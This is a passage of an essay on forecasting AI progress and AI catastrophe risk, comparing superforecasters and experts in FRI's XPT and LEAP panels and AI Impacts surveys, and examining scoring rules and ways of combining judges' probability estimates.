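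The first survey for the trial also provides a rough check on the earlier study's conditional forecasts. In that study, the median expert expected the risk to be 1.5% if AI matched the virologists by early 2026. AI had already done so when FRI surveyed the second panel, but that panel's median was still 0.3%, even though its question was broader and counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage as well as those that killed 100,000 people. The panels contained different mixes of people, and some members of the second may not have heard about the test. Still, the fivefold rise that experts had predicted did not appear, which is another reason to be careful with people's predictions of how they would change their minds.

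### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey in which it repeatedly asks the same people questions about AI. The experts are AI scientists, people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, so many of them study the effects of AI rather than build it. FRI also recruited 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

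*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty, and the rest from disagreement between experts. A median expert forecast therefore hides a good deal of disagreement.

Few LEAP questions have resolved, but some early results resemble those from the XPT. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score an AI would achieve on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

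The result represents a small number of problems. A reader commented that the relevant set had only 15, so 33% means five solved, and the experts' 14% means about two. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. By this count, GPT-5.2 solved two more than those models had together. The median expert was still too cautious, since the forecast for 2026 can no longer resolve below 33%.

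The two groups' forecasts were closer together in the panel's survey of April and May 2026. Panelists forecast METR's time horizon, the length of the longest software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. At the start of the survey, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. For the end of 2026, the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Both medians then looked too low, because more than seven months remained and the record could only rise.

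*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also shows how the superforecasters' views have changed. In 2025, and again nine months later, FRI asked panelists to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards count as a seven on the scale, electricity as an eight and the rise of humans as a ten.

| Mean expected level of AI's importance by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
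|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters moved almost twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups halved. On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts, whereas in 2022 they generally expected less. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, and the experts' was 2030. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047, three years before the median expert.

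#### Forecasting the forecasters

LEAP also asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on FRI's ForecastBench test. The superforecasters' median answer was 2028, the experts' was 2030 and the public's was 2033. In July 2026 FRI announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on the test. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains that parity here means the two are statistically indistinguishable. De Neufville works with Preseen, which builds such systems, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

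The question remains open because parity does not count as a win, but the superforecasters' date seems likely to be the closest of the three. Their forecasts may also reflect quirks of the test. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that several of them expected an early AI win for reasons unrelated to judgment. For instance, the human scores date from 2024, and FRI tests so many systems that one may eventually pass by luck.

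AI has also come close to the best human forecasters in other competitions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026. AIs also took second and fifth place, and humans took third and fourth. In another contest, described in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the margin had been 20 points.

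#### A question that FRI misreported

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) at first misreported some LEAP figures as probabilities. It described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and reported that experts gave the rapid one a 23% probability. It had actually asked them what share of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI at that time. A panelist might be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the others to call it rapid. Readers pointed out the error in comments on *Introducing LEAP*, and FRI corrected its report. One critic also complained that even the slow scenario described very capable AI, which left no suitable choice for someone who expected less.

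### The AI Impacts surveys

LEAP follows the same people over time, whereas AI Impacts has sent repeated surveys to large numbers of AI researchers. They have no superforecasters for comparison, but they show how stable the experts' dates are. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues when machines would be able to do human work. It put the question in two ways:

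| Date by which researchers gave a 50% chance | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |

A 13-year change in forecasts between surveys one year apart is large. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the surveys, so it was reasonable for researchers to expect faster progress. But they would have revised their forecasts less if they had given enough weight in 2022 to the possibility of such rapid progress. The revision is consistent with the XPT results, in which AI experts also underestimated progress.

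The wording of the question affected the forecasts even more than the year of the survey. Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too, and the forecast dates for the two should be close. In 2023 they were 69 years apart, about five times as far as the earlier date had moved since the previous survey. Someone reporting when researchers expect human-level AI could therefore give a date around the middle of this century or one in the next, depending on which question they quoted.

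Wording also affected the answers about danger. Depending on how AI Impacts phrased the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Superforecasters have this problem too, as their very different answers about AGI and APS systems showed. But the surveys are a reason not to treat any single median date from researchers as the field's view. They also make it hard to score the researchers as a group, because one of their answers could turn out roughly right and the other wrong by decades.

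### From the speed of progress to the risk of harm

AI experts have a better record than superforecasters on how fast AI's test scores would rise after 2022. There is little reason to prefer the experts on more recent questions, where superforecasters have expected as much progress or more, and superforecasters did better on the one laboratory trial. The most consistent finding is that both groups have underestimated AI test results. A funder could reasonably adjust either group's forecasts of test results upwards, but not their forecasts of what AI will do outside tests.

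How much should this change anyone's estimate of catastrophe? LEAP's survey of May and June 2026 helps to answer this, because it asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, as the XPT defined it, under different speeds of progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave these answers:

| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
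|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Consider an expert who accepts the figures for 2100 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, thinks progress must be either slow or rapid. If this expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, the overall risk is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

Suppose that a run of surprising test results raises the chance of rapid progress to 60%. The overall risk is then

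0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%.

The expert made a large error about the speed of AI progress, but correcting it almost doubles the risk estimate, and even certainty about rapid progress would raise it only to 10%. The 20% and 60% are invented for this example. LEAP's 23% cannot replace them because it is a forecast of panelists' answers.

Test results can only inform the weights in this calculation. They do not show whether 10% is the right figure for a world of rapid progress, since that depends on what goals AI systems will have, how well people can control them and how governments will respond. A forecaster could predict every test score correctly and still be badly wrong about all of these. The estimates also depend on which experts are asked. The XPT's AI experts had put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, higher than the 10% LEAP's experts gave for rapid progress. LEAP's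 experts gave 2% for slow progress, close to the 2.13% that the XPT superforecasters gave without assuming any particular rate of progress.

Smaller harms may provide evidence sooner. LEAP asked whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. For both experts and superforecasters, the median chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031 is 25%. Superforecasters are the more pessimistic group here, but the result will be only weak evidence about which of the two groups is more accurate. It will favour the superforecasters by a factor of 1.13 if the event happens and the experts by a factor of 1.27 if it does not.

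## Can a panel be assessed before the outcome is known?

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to use it, but an organiser can compare forecasters' answers with one another now. Two scoring rules do this. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for accurately predicting what another skilled group will say. The Bayesian truth serum rewards people whose answer turns out to be more common than the panel predicted. Both are meant to make people work hard and answer honestly.

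### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting people with strong forecasting records and dividing them into two teams that cannot communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and closer predictions earn larger prizes.

Suppose the question is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, and the other team's median is 4%. A forecaster who said 5% misses it by one percentage point, and one who said 10% misses it by six. The penalty is the square of the miss, so the second forecaster's is 36 times as large. Neither penalty depends on whether the catastrophe happens.

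Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* that if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on.

Forecasters could also converge on an answer that takes little effort. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, find a figure of 100 million with a quick search, or build a careful model that gives 500 million. They win only if all three answers match. Once they match, nobody gains by changing their answer, whether it is zero, 100 million or 500 million. But if Anna always builds the careful model, and Bob and Charlie know that someone does, they will build it too, because they can't win otherwise.

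This solution requires that the prize be worth the effort, that the forecasters know at least one of them will work hard, and that they all believe careful work leads everyone to the same answer. The last condition is hard to meet on AI. In FRI's adversarial collaboration, the two groups were still far apart after weeks of careful work.

The paper also has a more general model, in which forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. If α is the weight a forecaster gives to being right and π is the weight she gives to matching the others, her best forecast is

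(α × her own estimate + π × the average she expects from the others) / (α + π).

Honesty pays if she expects the others to average what she believes herself. But suppose she believes the risk is 10%, expects the others to average 4%, and cares three times as much about matching them as about being right. Her best forecast is then

(1 × 10% + 3 × 4%) / 4 = 5.5%,

so the rule pays her to report little more than half of her real estimate. The model avoids this problem by assuming that forecasters start with no shared opinion about the answer. People who forecast AI risk usually do have one. An XPT participant with unusual evidence, for example, could reasonably have expected the others to stay near the 5% estimates in the background material.

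Private information creates a similar difficulty, because someone who has read an untranslated article might ignore it on the grounds that the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This helps only if whoever finds it can persuade their teammates, since one changed forecast barely moves the team's median. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, which organisers can make harder by keeping the teams anonymous or having more than two teams.

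### How reciprocal scoring performed

In June 2021 Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the rule on 1,284 people recruited online. They asked participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as Covid-19 cases in India, the price of oil and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned the participants to three groups and offered $100 prizes in each. One group competed to be closest to the real outcomes, and another to be closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, a lottery decided the winners.

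The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower numbers are better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasts raised its average.

| Group | Error of best guesses | Error across the full range of values |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
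| The 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring clearly did better than the lottery. On best guesses, it did about as well as scoring against outcomes (p = 0.40). When participants also had to say how high or low each quantity might go, scoring against outcomes did slightly better (p = 0.03).

This test was easier in one respect than the task the rule is meant for. Participants were trying to match a target panel of superforecasters who had a strong incentive to find the truth, because they were competing for accuracy on questions that would resolve within weeks. Nobody can give that incentive to a panel answering questions about 2100.

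A second study came closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of Covid-19, first with no new policy and then under each of 13 policies or combinations. Each person's bonus depended on the other team's median forecast. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Together they expected a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 in 2020.

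They were much less accurate about the total. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The paper describes the 2020 total as close to the forecasters' 75th percentile, the level they thought deaths had a 25% chance of exceeding. But its appendix puts the 75th percentile at 333,000 and the 95th at 450,000, so the real total was well above what they thought likely.

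The ranking is harder to check because the United States never tried most of these policies in the form the teams considered. Later research supported the teams' view that banning large gatherings does little. But it found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy. Governments often issued looser orders than the one the teams considered, which may explain some of the difference.

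Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by 15% on average.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the panel will choose each answer. The organiser then scores each answer with the formula

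ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer that is more common than predicted earns a positive score, even if only a minority chose it.

Suppose a panel is asked whether the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is above 5%. On average, the panelists predict that 20% of them will say yes, but 30% do. Each panelist who said yes scores ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.41, and each who said no scores ln(0.70 / 0.80) = −0.13.

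A second score rewards good predictions of the shares. Someone who predicted that 25% would say yes gets

0.30 × ln(0.25 / 0.30) + 0.70 × ln(0.75 / 0.70) ≈ −0.006,

while someone who predicted 10% gets −0.15. A perfect prediction would get zero.

Honesty can pay under this rule because a person's own opinion is evidence of what other people think. Imagine that, before anyone forms an opinion, the whole panel agrees on two equally likely possibilities. Either 60% of members will come to believe the answer is yes, or 20% will. Someone who comes to believe yes is three times as likely to do so in the first case as in the second, so she now gives the first case a 75% chance. She expects 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% of the panel to agree with her. By the same reasoning, someone who believes no expects only 33% to believe yes. If everyone else is honest, the two can expect these scores for their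 answers:

| What the person believes | Expected score for saying yes | Expected score for saying no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| No | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both do best by saying what they believe, as long as the others are honest and the panel is large enough that one person's answer barely affects the shares. The panel must also share the starting beliefs of 60% and 20%, though the organiser doesn't need to know them. People who disagree about AI may not share starting beliefs, since they often disagree about how common their own views are.

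Most tests of the rule concern facts about the respondents themselves. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, mainly used recognition questions, which ask whether people have heard of something. Karger and colleagues report that a later experiment by Frank and others found that the rule made people more honest in online surveys. Evidence that the rule makes people more honest about what they recognise does not show that honest people can predict future events. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* describes a project that applied the rule to political forecasts and was funded by the same IARPA programme that produced the superforecasters.

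### Can a panel agree and be wrong?

The main objection to both rules is that panel members can share a mistake. In the example above, people who said yes receive 0.41 whether or not AI is dangerous.

Such a rule could penalise someone for being right, as the XPT's questions on AI progress show. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI less than a 10% chance of winning Olympiad gold by July 2025. Suppose a participant had put the chance at 60% and expected other well-informed people to say about 40%. That participant would have been far more accurate about AI than either group, but would have earned a poor reciprocal score for misjudging the other participants.

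Karger, Monrad and colleagues reply that superforecasters have been well calibrated on a wide range of questions, so a forecaster has little reason to expect them to be biased in a particular direction. This is reasonable for elections and oil prices but less convincing for AI test results, which superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated. A forecaster who knows this may expect the next panel to underestimate them too, and would then earn more by matching the panel's low forecasts than by reporting an honest belief.

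A better defence of reciprocal scoring is that long-run questions would usually go unscored without it. In the 2021 experiment, people who expected no score for accuracy did worse than people who tried to match the superforecasters. Reciprocal scoring can therefore be worth using to encourage effort, even if a good score does not show that a forecast is correct.

Prelec and two colleagues instead propose choosing the answer that is more popular than the panel predicted. Suppose a survey asks people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how they expect others to answer. Many people wrongly say yes because Philadelphia is the state's best-known city. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect this mistake, so they too predict many yes answers. "No" is therefore more common than predicted, and the method chooses it even though most people said yes.

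The method works when the people who know the answer also know that most others will get it wrong. In the XPT, the participants who were most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. If they were right about the danger, the method would probably have failed to identify them, because unlike the people who knew about Harrisburg, they underestimated how many others would be wrong.

### Predicting other people's forecasts in the XPT

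The Forecasting Research Institute found that the XPT participants who best predicted other people's forecasts (those with the highest intersubjective accuracy) gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Karger and colleagues found overestimates among strong proponents of AI risk, which fits this pattern.

This result may have several explanations other than the lower forecasts being more likely to be right. One is how the guesses are scored. Suppose two participants predict the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI, which was 0.38%. One guesses 0.01%, which is too low by a factor of 38, and the other guesses 3%, which is too high by a factor of eight. If the organisers score them by squared distance in percentage points, the first misses by 0.37 points and the second by 2.62, so the second participant's penalty is about 50 times as large. A guess that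 is too low can never miss by more than 0.38 points. If pessimists tend to assume that others share their views, this rule will make them look like poor judges of other people, while someone who wrongly assumes that everyone is unconcerned will receive only a small penalty.

Overestimating how many people agree with you is not necessarily a sign of poor reasoning either. In the truth-serum example, a person who believes yes expects 50% of the panel to agree. If 20% of the panel believes yes, she has overestimated that share by 30 percentage points, while someone who believes no has overestimated it by only 13. Both reasoned correctly from what they knew. This defense is weaker for the XPT's participants, because they had seen many of one another's forecasts.

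A person can know what other people think about AI without knowing what AI will do. Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risk. If those with lower forecasts simply had better judgment, they would probably have been more accurate on the questions that have since resolved.

A commenter on the institute's announcement also pointed to evidence in the other direction. Samotsvety and Metaculus had done particularly well in Scott Alexander's forecasting competitions, and both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was very small and that membership of the same community might explain the pattern.

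Still, a worried person who had taken other people's agreement as support for their own view should become somewhat less confident if they learn that the others are less worried than they thought.

FRI plans to test whether skill at predicting others' forecasts is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting. It will compare participants' accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, which made the case for these methods before the tournament, acknowledges that the gains might be modest and limited to forecasts of the next one to five years. It argues that even this would be very valuable, because better short-range forecasts of disasters could save many lives.

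### Forecasts that have had decades to resolve

Old forecasts offer more direct evidence about long-range accuracy. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined past forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from them. Many were too vague to judge. Others were precise, but the information needed to check them was hard to find. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were and often had little incentive to be accurate.

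In most cases Muehlhauser also had no simple rule to compare the forecasts with, so he couldn't tell how difficult they had been. Correctly predicting in 1990 that France would still exist in 2015, for example, took no special skill. His review is therefore not evidence that long-range forecasting fails. Open Philanthropy, which published it, planned to keep making long-range forecasts with probabilities so that it could eventually learn from its own record.

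*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) avoids several of these problems. It uses questions that Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997 as a small addition to his study of political experts. Forecasters gave probabilities that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Some also forecast changes in national borders. The last questions resolved in 2022.

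Specialists were more accurate than generalists about the spread of nuclear weapons, but not about borders. Accuracy fell for forecasts further into the future, and it fell faster on topics where specialists had no advantage in the short run. This is modest evidence for preferring domain experts on long-range questions about topics where they already do better in the short run. The study, like Tetlock's main one, included no superforecasters.

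A single rare event could also have erased the specialists' advantage in accuracy. The advantage disappeared when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had happened, though it grew when they rescored them as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022.

Tetlock and colleagues list serious weaknesses in their own study. The samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude, the probability scale was flawed and the forecasters had little time to think. The researchers also deliberately chose slow-changing subjects, with a base rate of change between 5% and 25% over 25 years, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance of success. Extinction by AI would not have qualified, because it has never happened and AI is changing quickly. The study is good evidence that people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but it does not show that anyone can forecast an unprecedented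 disaster.

#### Do the forecasts fit together?

The same study considers another test that doesn't require waiting, which is whether someone's forecasts for different periods are consistent. If an event has a constant, independent chance *f* of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ.

A 1% yearly chance of nuclear war gives a 63.4% chance over a century. People who add up the yearly chances get 100%, and people who ignore the longer period stay near 1%. A forecaster who makes the second mistake can give a sensible answer for the next five years but one that is much too low for the next hundred.

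The consistency test is less useful when the yearly risk may change. The XPT superforecasters' medians for extinction by AI imply an average yearly risk of about 0.0015% between 2030 and 2050, and about 0.007% between 2050 and 2100. The AI experts' medians imply about 0.054% and 0.038% for the same periods. The superforecasters' yearly figure rises almost fivefold after 2050, while the experts' falls by about 30%. Either pattern could be reasonable, depending on when dangerous AI arrives and whether people learn to control it. The test can identify careless forecasters, but forecasters who pass it can still disagree by any amount.

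### The trouble with very small probabilities

All these methods assume that the number someone writes down matches what they believe, which is doubtful when the probability is very small. FRI asked 912 American college graduates about the chance of human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, FRI asked people from the same sample to answer in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, and gave them examples of unlikely events. Their estimates were about a million times lower, equivalent to a drop from 5% to about 1 in 20 million.

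The danger itself had not changed between the surveys. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announcement suggested that people usually see percentages between about 5% and 95%, as in election forecasts, and associate odds with lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might therefore write "1%" on one form and "1 in a million" on another and mean much the same thing. Another commenter thought the examples of unlikely events had done more to lower the answers. FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its result does not show which had the larger effect.

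Taking the median protects against an occasional slip. If 99 people answer one in a million and one person mistakenly enters 50%, the average rises to about 0.5%, while the median stays at one in a million. But a misleading format can shift nearly everyone's answer, which shifts the median too.

An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller for the XPT's participants, because most of the experts had already considered the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The first commenter agreed but replied that even a much smaller effect could be enormous. The commenter supposed that a switch to odds lowered superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four. In that case, the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI would fall from 0.38% to 0.00038%, and the experts' would fall from 3% to 0.0003%.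 The experts' median would go from about eight times the superforecasters' to slightly below it. These reductions are invented, but they show why it is risky to treat the size of the gap as settled when FRI has tested the wording only on the public.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that expected frequencies may be more useful than percentages for probabilities below 1%. It also warns against comparing "1 in x" figures with different denominators, because some readers see that 700 is larger than 500 and conclude that 1 in 700 is the greater risk. A common denominator avoids this error. The two groups' forecasts of extinction by AI then become 38 in 10,000 and 300 in 10,000. This makes existing forecasts easier to compare, but it does not show which format best elicits what a forecaster believes.

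Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, acknowledged in an interview with 80,000 Hours that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the XPT's figures could be too high or too low. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better methods for such forecasts as one of five topics for FRI's next research, and an FRI employee wrote that a project was under way. One commenter proposed an experiment in which some people would answer in percentages after seeing examples of very unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and others would answer in odds after seeing common ones, such as a coin landing tails. If the first group gave lower estimates, the examples would be a more likely cause of the drop than the odds format.

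## How should a contest choose its judges and handle a split between them?

The table compares superforecasters, domain experts and a funder's own staff as judges.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Funder's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from the funder | No stake in AI grants, though the funder may pay for the panel | Varies; some share the funder's social circles or want its grants | None |
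| Technical understanding | Uneven; ten of the 21 who reviewed Carlsmith's report had AI expertise | Strong, but often in one speciality | Uneven |
| Practice with probabilities | Years of scored forecasts | Usually little | They use credences at work, but entrants can't check their accuracy |
| Time needed to learn the subject | Often tens of hours | Little for the technology, more for politics or war | Little |
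| Credibility | With entrants who distrust the funder | With policymakers and academics | With entrants who want to change the funder's spending |

Outside experts may not be impartial. A researcher who has spent ten years on the dangers of AI could lose grants and standing if those dangers turned out to be small, and an engineer at an AI company has the opposite interest. Scott Alexander wondered in Astral Codex Ten whether the XPT's experts were unconsciously protecting their reputations, but there is little direct evidence that they were. Experts who exaggerated every danger would have exaggerated natural ones too, yet Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that experts and superforecasters gave almost identical forecasts, about 0.004%, for extinction from causes such as asteroids. Career interests could still affect forecasts about AI, which can't be checked against a long record.

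Superforecasters have less to lose, but they may rely too much on base rates when conditions change. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the XPT who was worried about AI, described how the field looks to someone who follows it through the news. People had exaggerated its progress for 75 years, and success had always seemed about 30 years away, so it was natural to expect the excitement of 2022 to fade too. Sceptics also pointed out that the internet had affected economic growth less than people predicted.

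Forecasts on one XPT question suggest that this caution reduced accuracy. The question was how much the largest AI training run would cost by 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was about $65 million. By the summer of 2023, a leaked estimate already put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. Karger expected both medians to prove too low, and the superforecasters' to be further off.

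Judges can learn a subject if they have enough time. The two judges of the Covid-19 debate spent about 100 hours each, and the median sceptic in FRI's adversarial collaboration spent 80. Contest judges also have to read the entries. In the comments on Schukraft and Favaloro's announcement, Schukraft advised entrants to aim for about 5,000 words. At that length, Open Philanthropy's 135 entries would total 675,000 words and take 45 hours to read at 250 words a minute, not counting time to check the arguments.

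Which judges seem credible depends on the audience. The Future Fund expected superforecasters to reassure sceptical entrants, but policymakers have told FRI that they would like a peer-reviewed survey of experts to cite. A commenter on Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* suggested adding famous judges, such as Elon Musk and the psychologist Steven Pinker, to attract people who normally ignored the subject, but thought they shouldn't have much influence over who won. That would limit the harm from their inexperience, but entrants might feel misled if these judges had no real say.

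A mixed panel could give its members different jobs. AI researchers could check technical claims, superforecasters could judge whether the evidence supports the probabilities, and the funder's staff could report whether an essay had changed their plans. People with both subject knowledge and forecasting practice would be especially useful, since they did best in the infectious-disease comparison. Neither AI prize divided the work this way.

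### How the averaging rule can decide the answer

When judges disagree, a contest that needs one number also needs a rule for combining their credences. The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by how many there are. For two judges, the geometric mean of odds multiplies their odds, takes the square root and converts the result back into a probability. The XPT medians for extinction by AI, 0.38% and 3%, correspond to odds of 0.003815 and 0.030928. The calculation is

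√(0.003815 × 0.030928) ≈ 0.01086,

which is a probability of 1.07%. The arithmetic mean is 1.69%.

The two rules differ more when the judges are further apart:

| Credences | Where they come from | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% and 3% | XPT medians, extinction by AI | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 0.12% and 20% | Final medians in the adversarial collaboration | 10% | 1.7% |
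| 0.0000001% and 30% | Claire and Riley in the same study | 15% | 0.002% |

In a prize contest, the method of averaging the judges' forecasts could decide who gets paid. Suppose the Future Fund had started at its published 15%, and two judges had finished at 0.12% and 20% after reading an essay. The arithmetic mean, 10%, would have stayed above the 7% threshold, so the essay would have won no threshold prize. The geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%, which is below the 3% threshold, so the essay would have won $1.5 million.

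Using the median does not avoid the problem, because the median of two numbers is their arithmetic mean. An organiser could instead take the median of all the judges' individual forecasts, but the result would then depend on the size of each group. In the XPT, 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered the extinction question. Even if every expert had given a higher probability than every superforecaster, the median of the 117 forecasts would have been a superforecaster's.

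### Which rule does the evidence support?

The arithmetic mean suits a funder who thinks one of the two groups is right but doesn't know which. If each is equally likely to be right, a project that cut the risk of extinction by a tenth would lower it by an expected 0.169 percentage points, or a tenth of the arithmetic mean. *Average probabilities, not log odds* also argues for the arithmetic mean when one expert says 1%, another says 10% and the listener has no reason to prefer either. That gives 5.5%, compared with 3.2% for the geometric mean of odds.

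The geometric mean makes more sense if each forecast already takes all the arguments into account. If the judges agree on how strong a new piece of evidence is, the geometric mean gives the same answer whether the organiser combines their credences before or after they update, whereas the arithmetic mean can give different answers. Suppose two judges are at 0.12% and 20%, and both learn something that doubles the odds of catastrophe. The arithmetic mean of their updated credences is 16.8%, but averaging first and then doubling the odds gives 18.3%.

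The geometric mean is also much more sensitive than the arithmetic mean to very small numbers. If the judge with the lower forecast changes it from 0.12% to 0.012%, the arithmetic mean hardly moves, but the geometric mean falls from 1.7% to 0.5%. This is helpful if the judge has strong evidence for the smaller number, but harmful if the judge has never had to distinguish one in a thousand from one in ten thousand. A median of many individual forecasts is safer when a few panel members may have answered carelessly.

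The geometric mean has been slightly more accurate on resolved questions. The table gives Brier scores for 847 Metaculus questions. The last row uses an extremised average, which was pushed further from 50% by raising the odds to the power of 2.5.

| Rule | Every forecast counts equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
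| Extremised geometric mean | 0.131 | 0.115 |

Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved accuracy more than changing the averaging rule did. The geometric mean also did better than the arithmetic mean and the median in a test with about 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions. But the two means usually differ by less than three percentage points when all the forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, so results on such questions are weak evidence about how to combine forecasts as far apart as 0.12% and 20%.

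#### When to push an average further

Extremising can improve a combined forecast when the judges have different evidence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) gives an example in which someone picks a coin at random from a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see the chosen coin land heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so each gives a 2/3 chance that it was picked. The combined forecast should be 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different flips. Their individual forecasts are the same in both cases, so an organiser who knows only those forecasts cannot tell which answer is right.

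*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) draws the general lesson that averaging is sensible when people's evidence largely overlaps, but that separate evidence should be added together. When two people start from the same odds and have entirely separate evidence, the calculation is

combined odds = (first person's odds × second person's odds) / starting odds.

In the coin example, this is (2 × 2) / 1 = 4, or a probability of 4/5.

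The starting odds of AI catastrophe are disputed, and changing them can reverse the result. If superforecasters and experts had both started at 50% and then reached the XPT medians from separate evidence, both would have found evidence against extinction, and its combined probability would be 0.012%. If both had started at 0.1%, the same medians would mean that both had found evidence for extinction, and the combined probability would be 10.5%.

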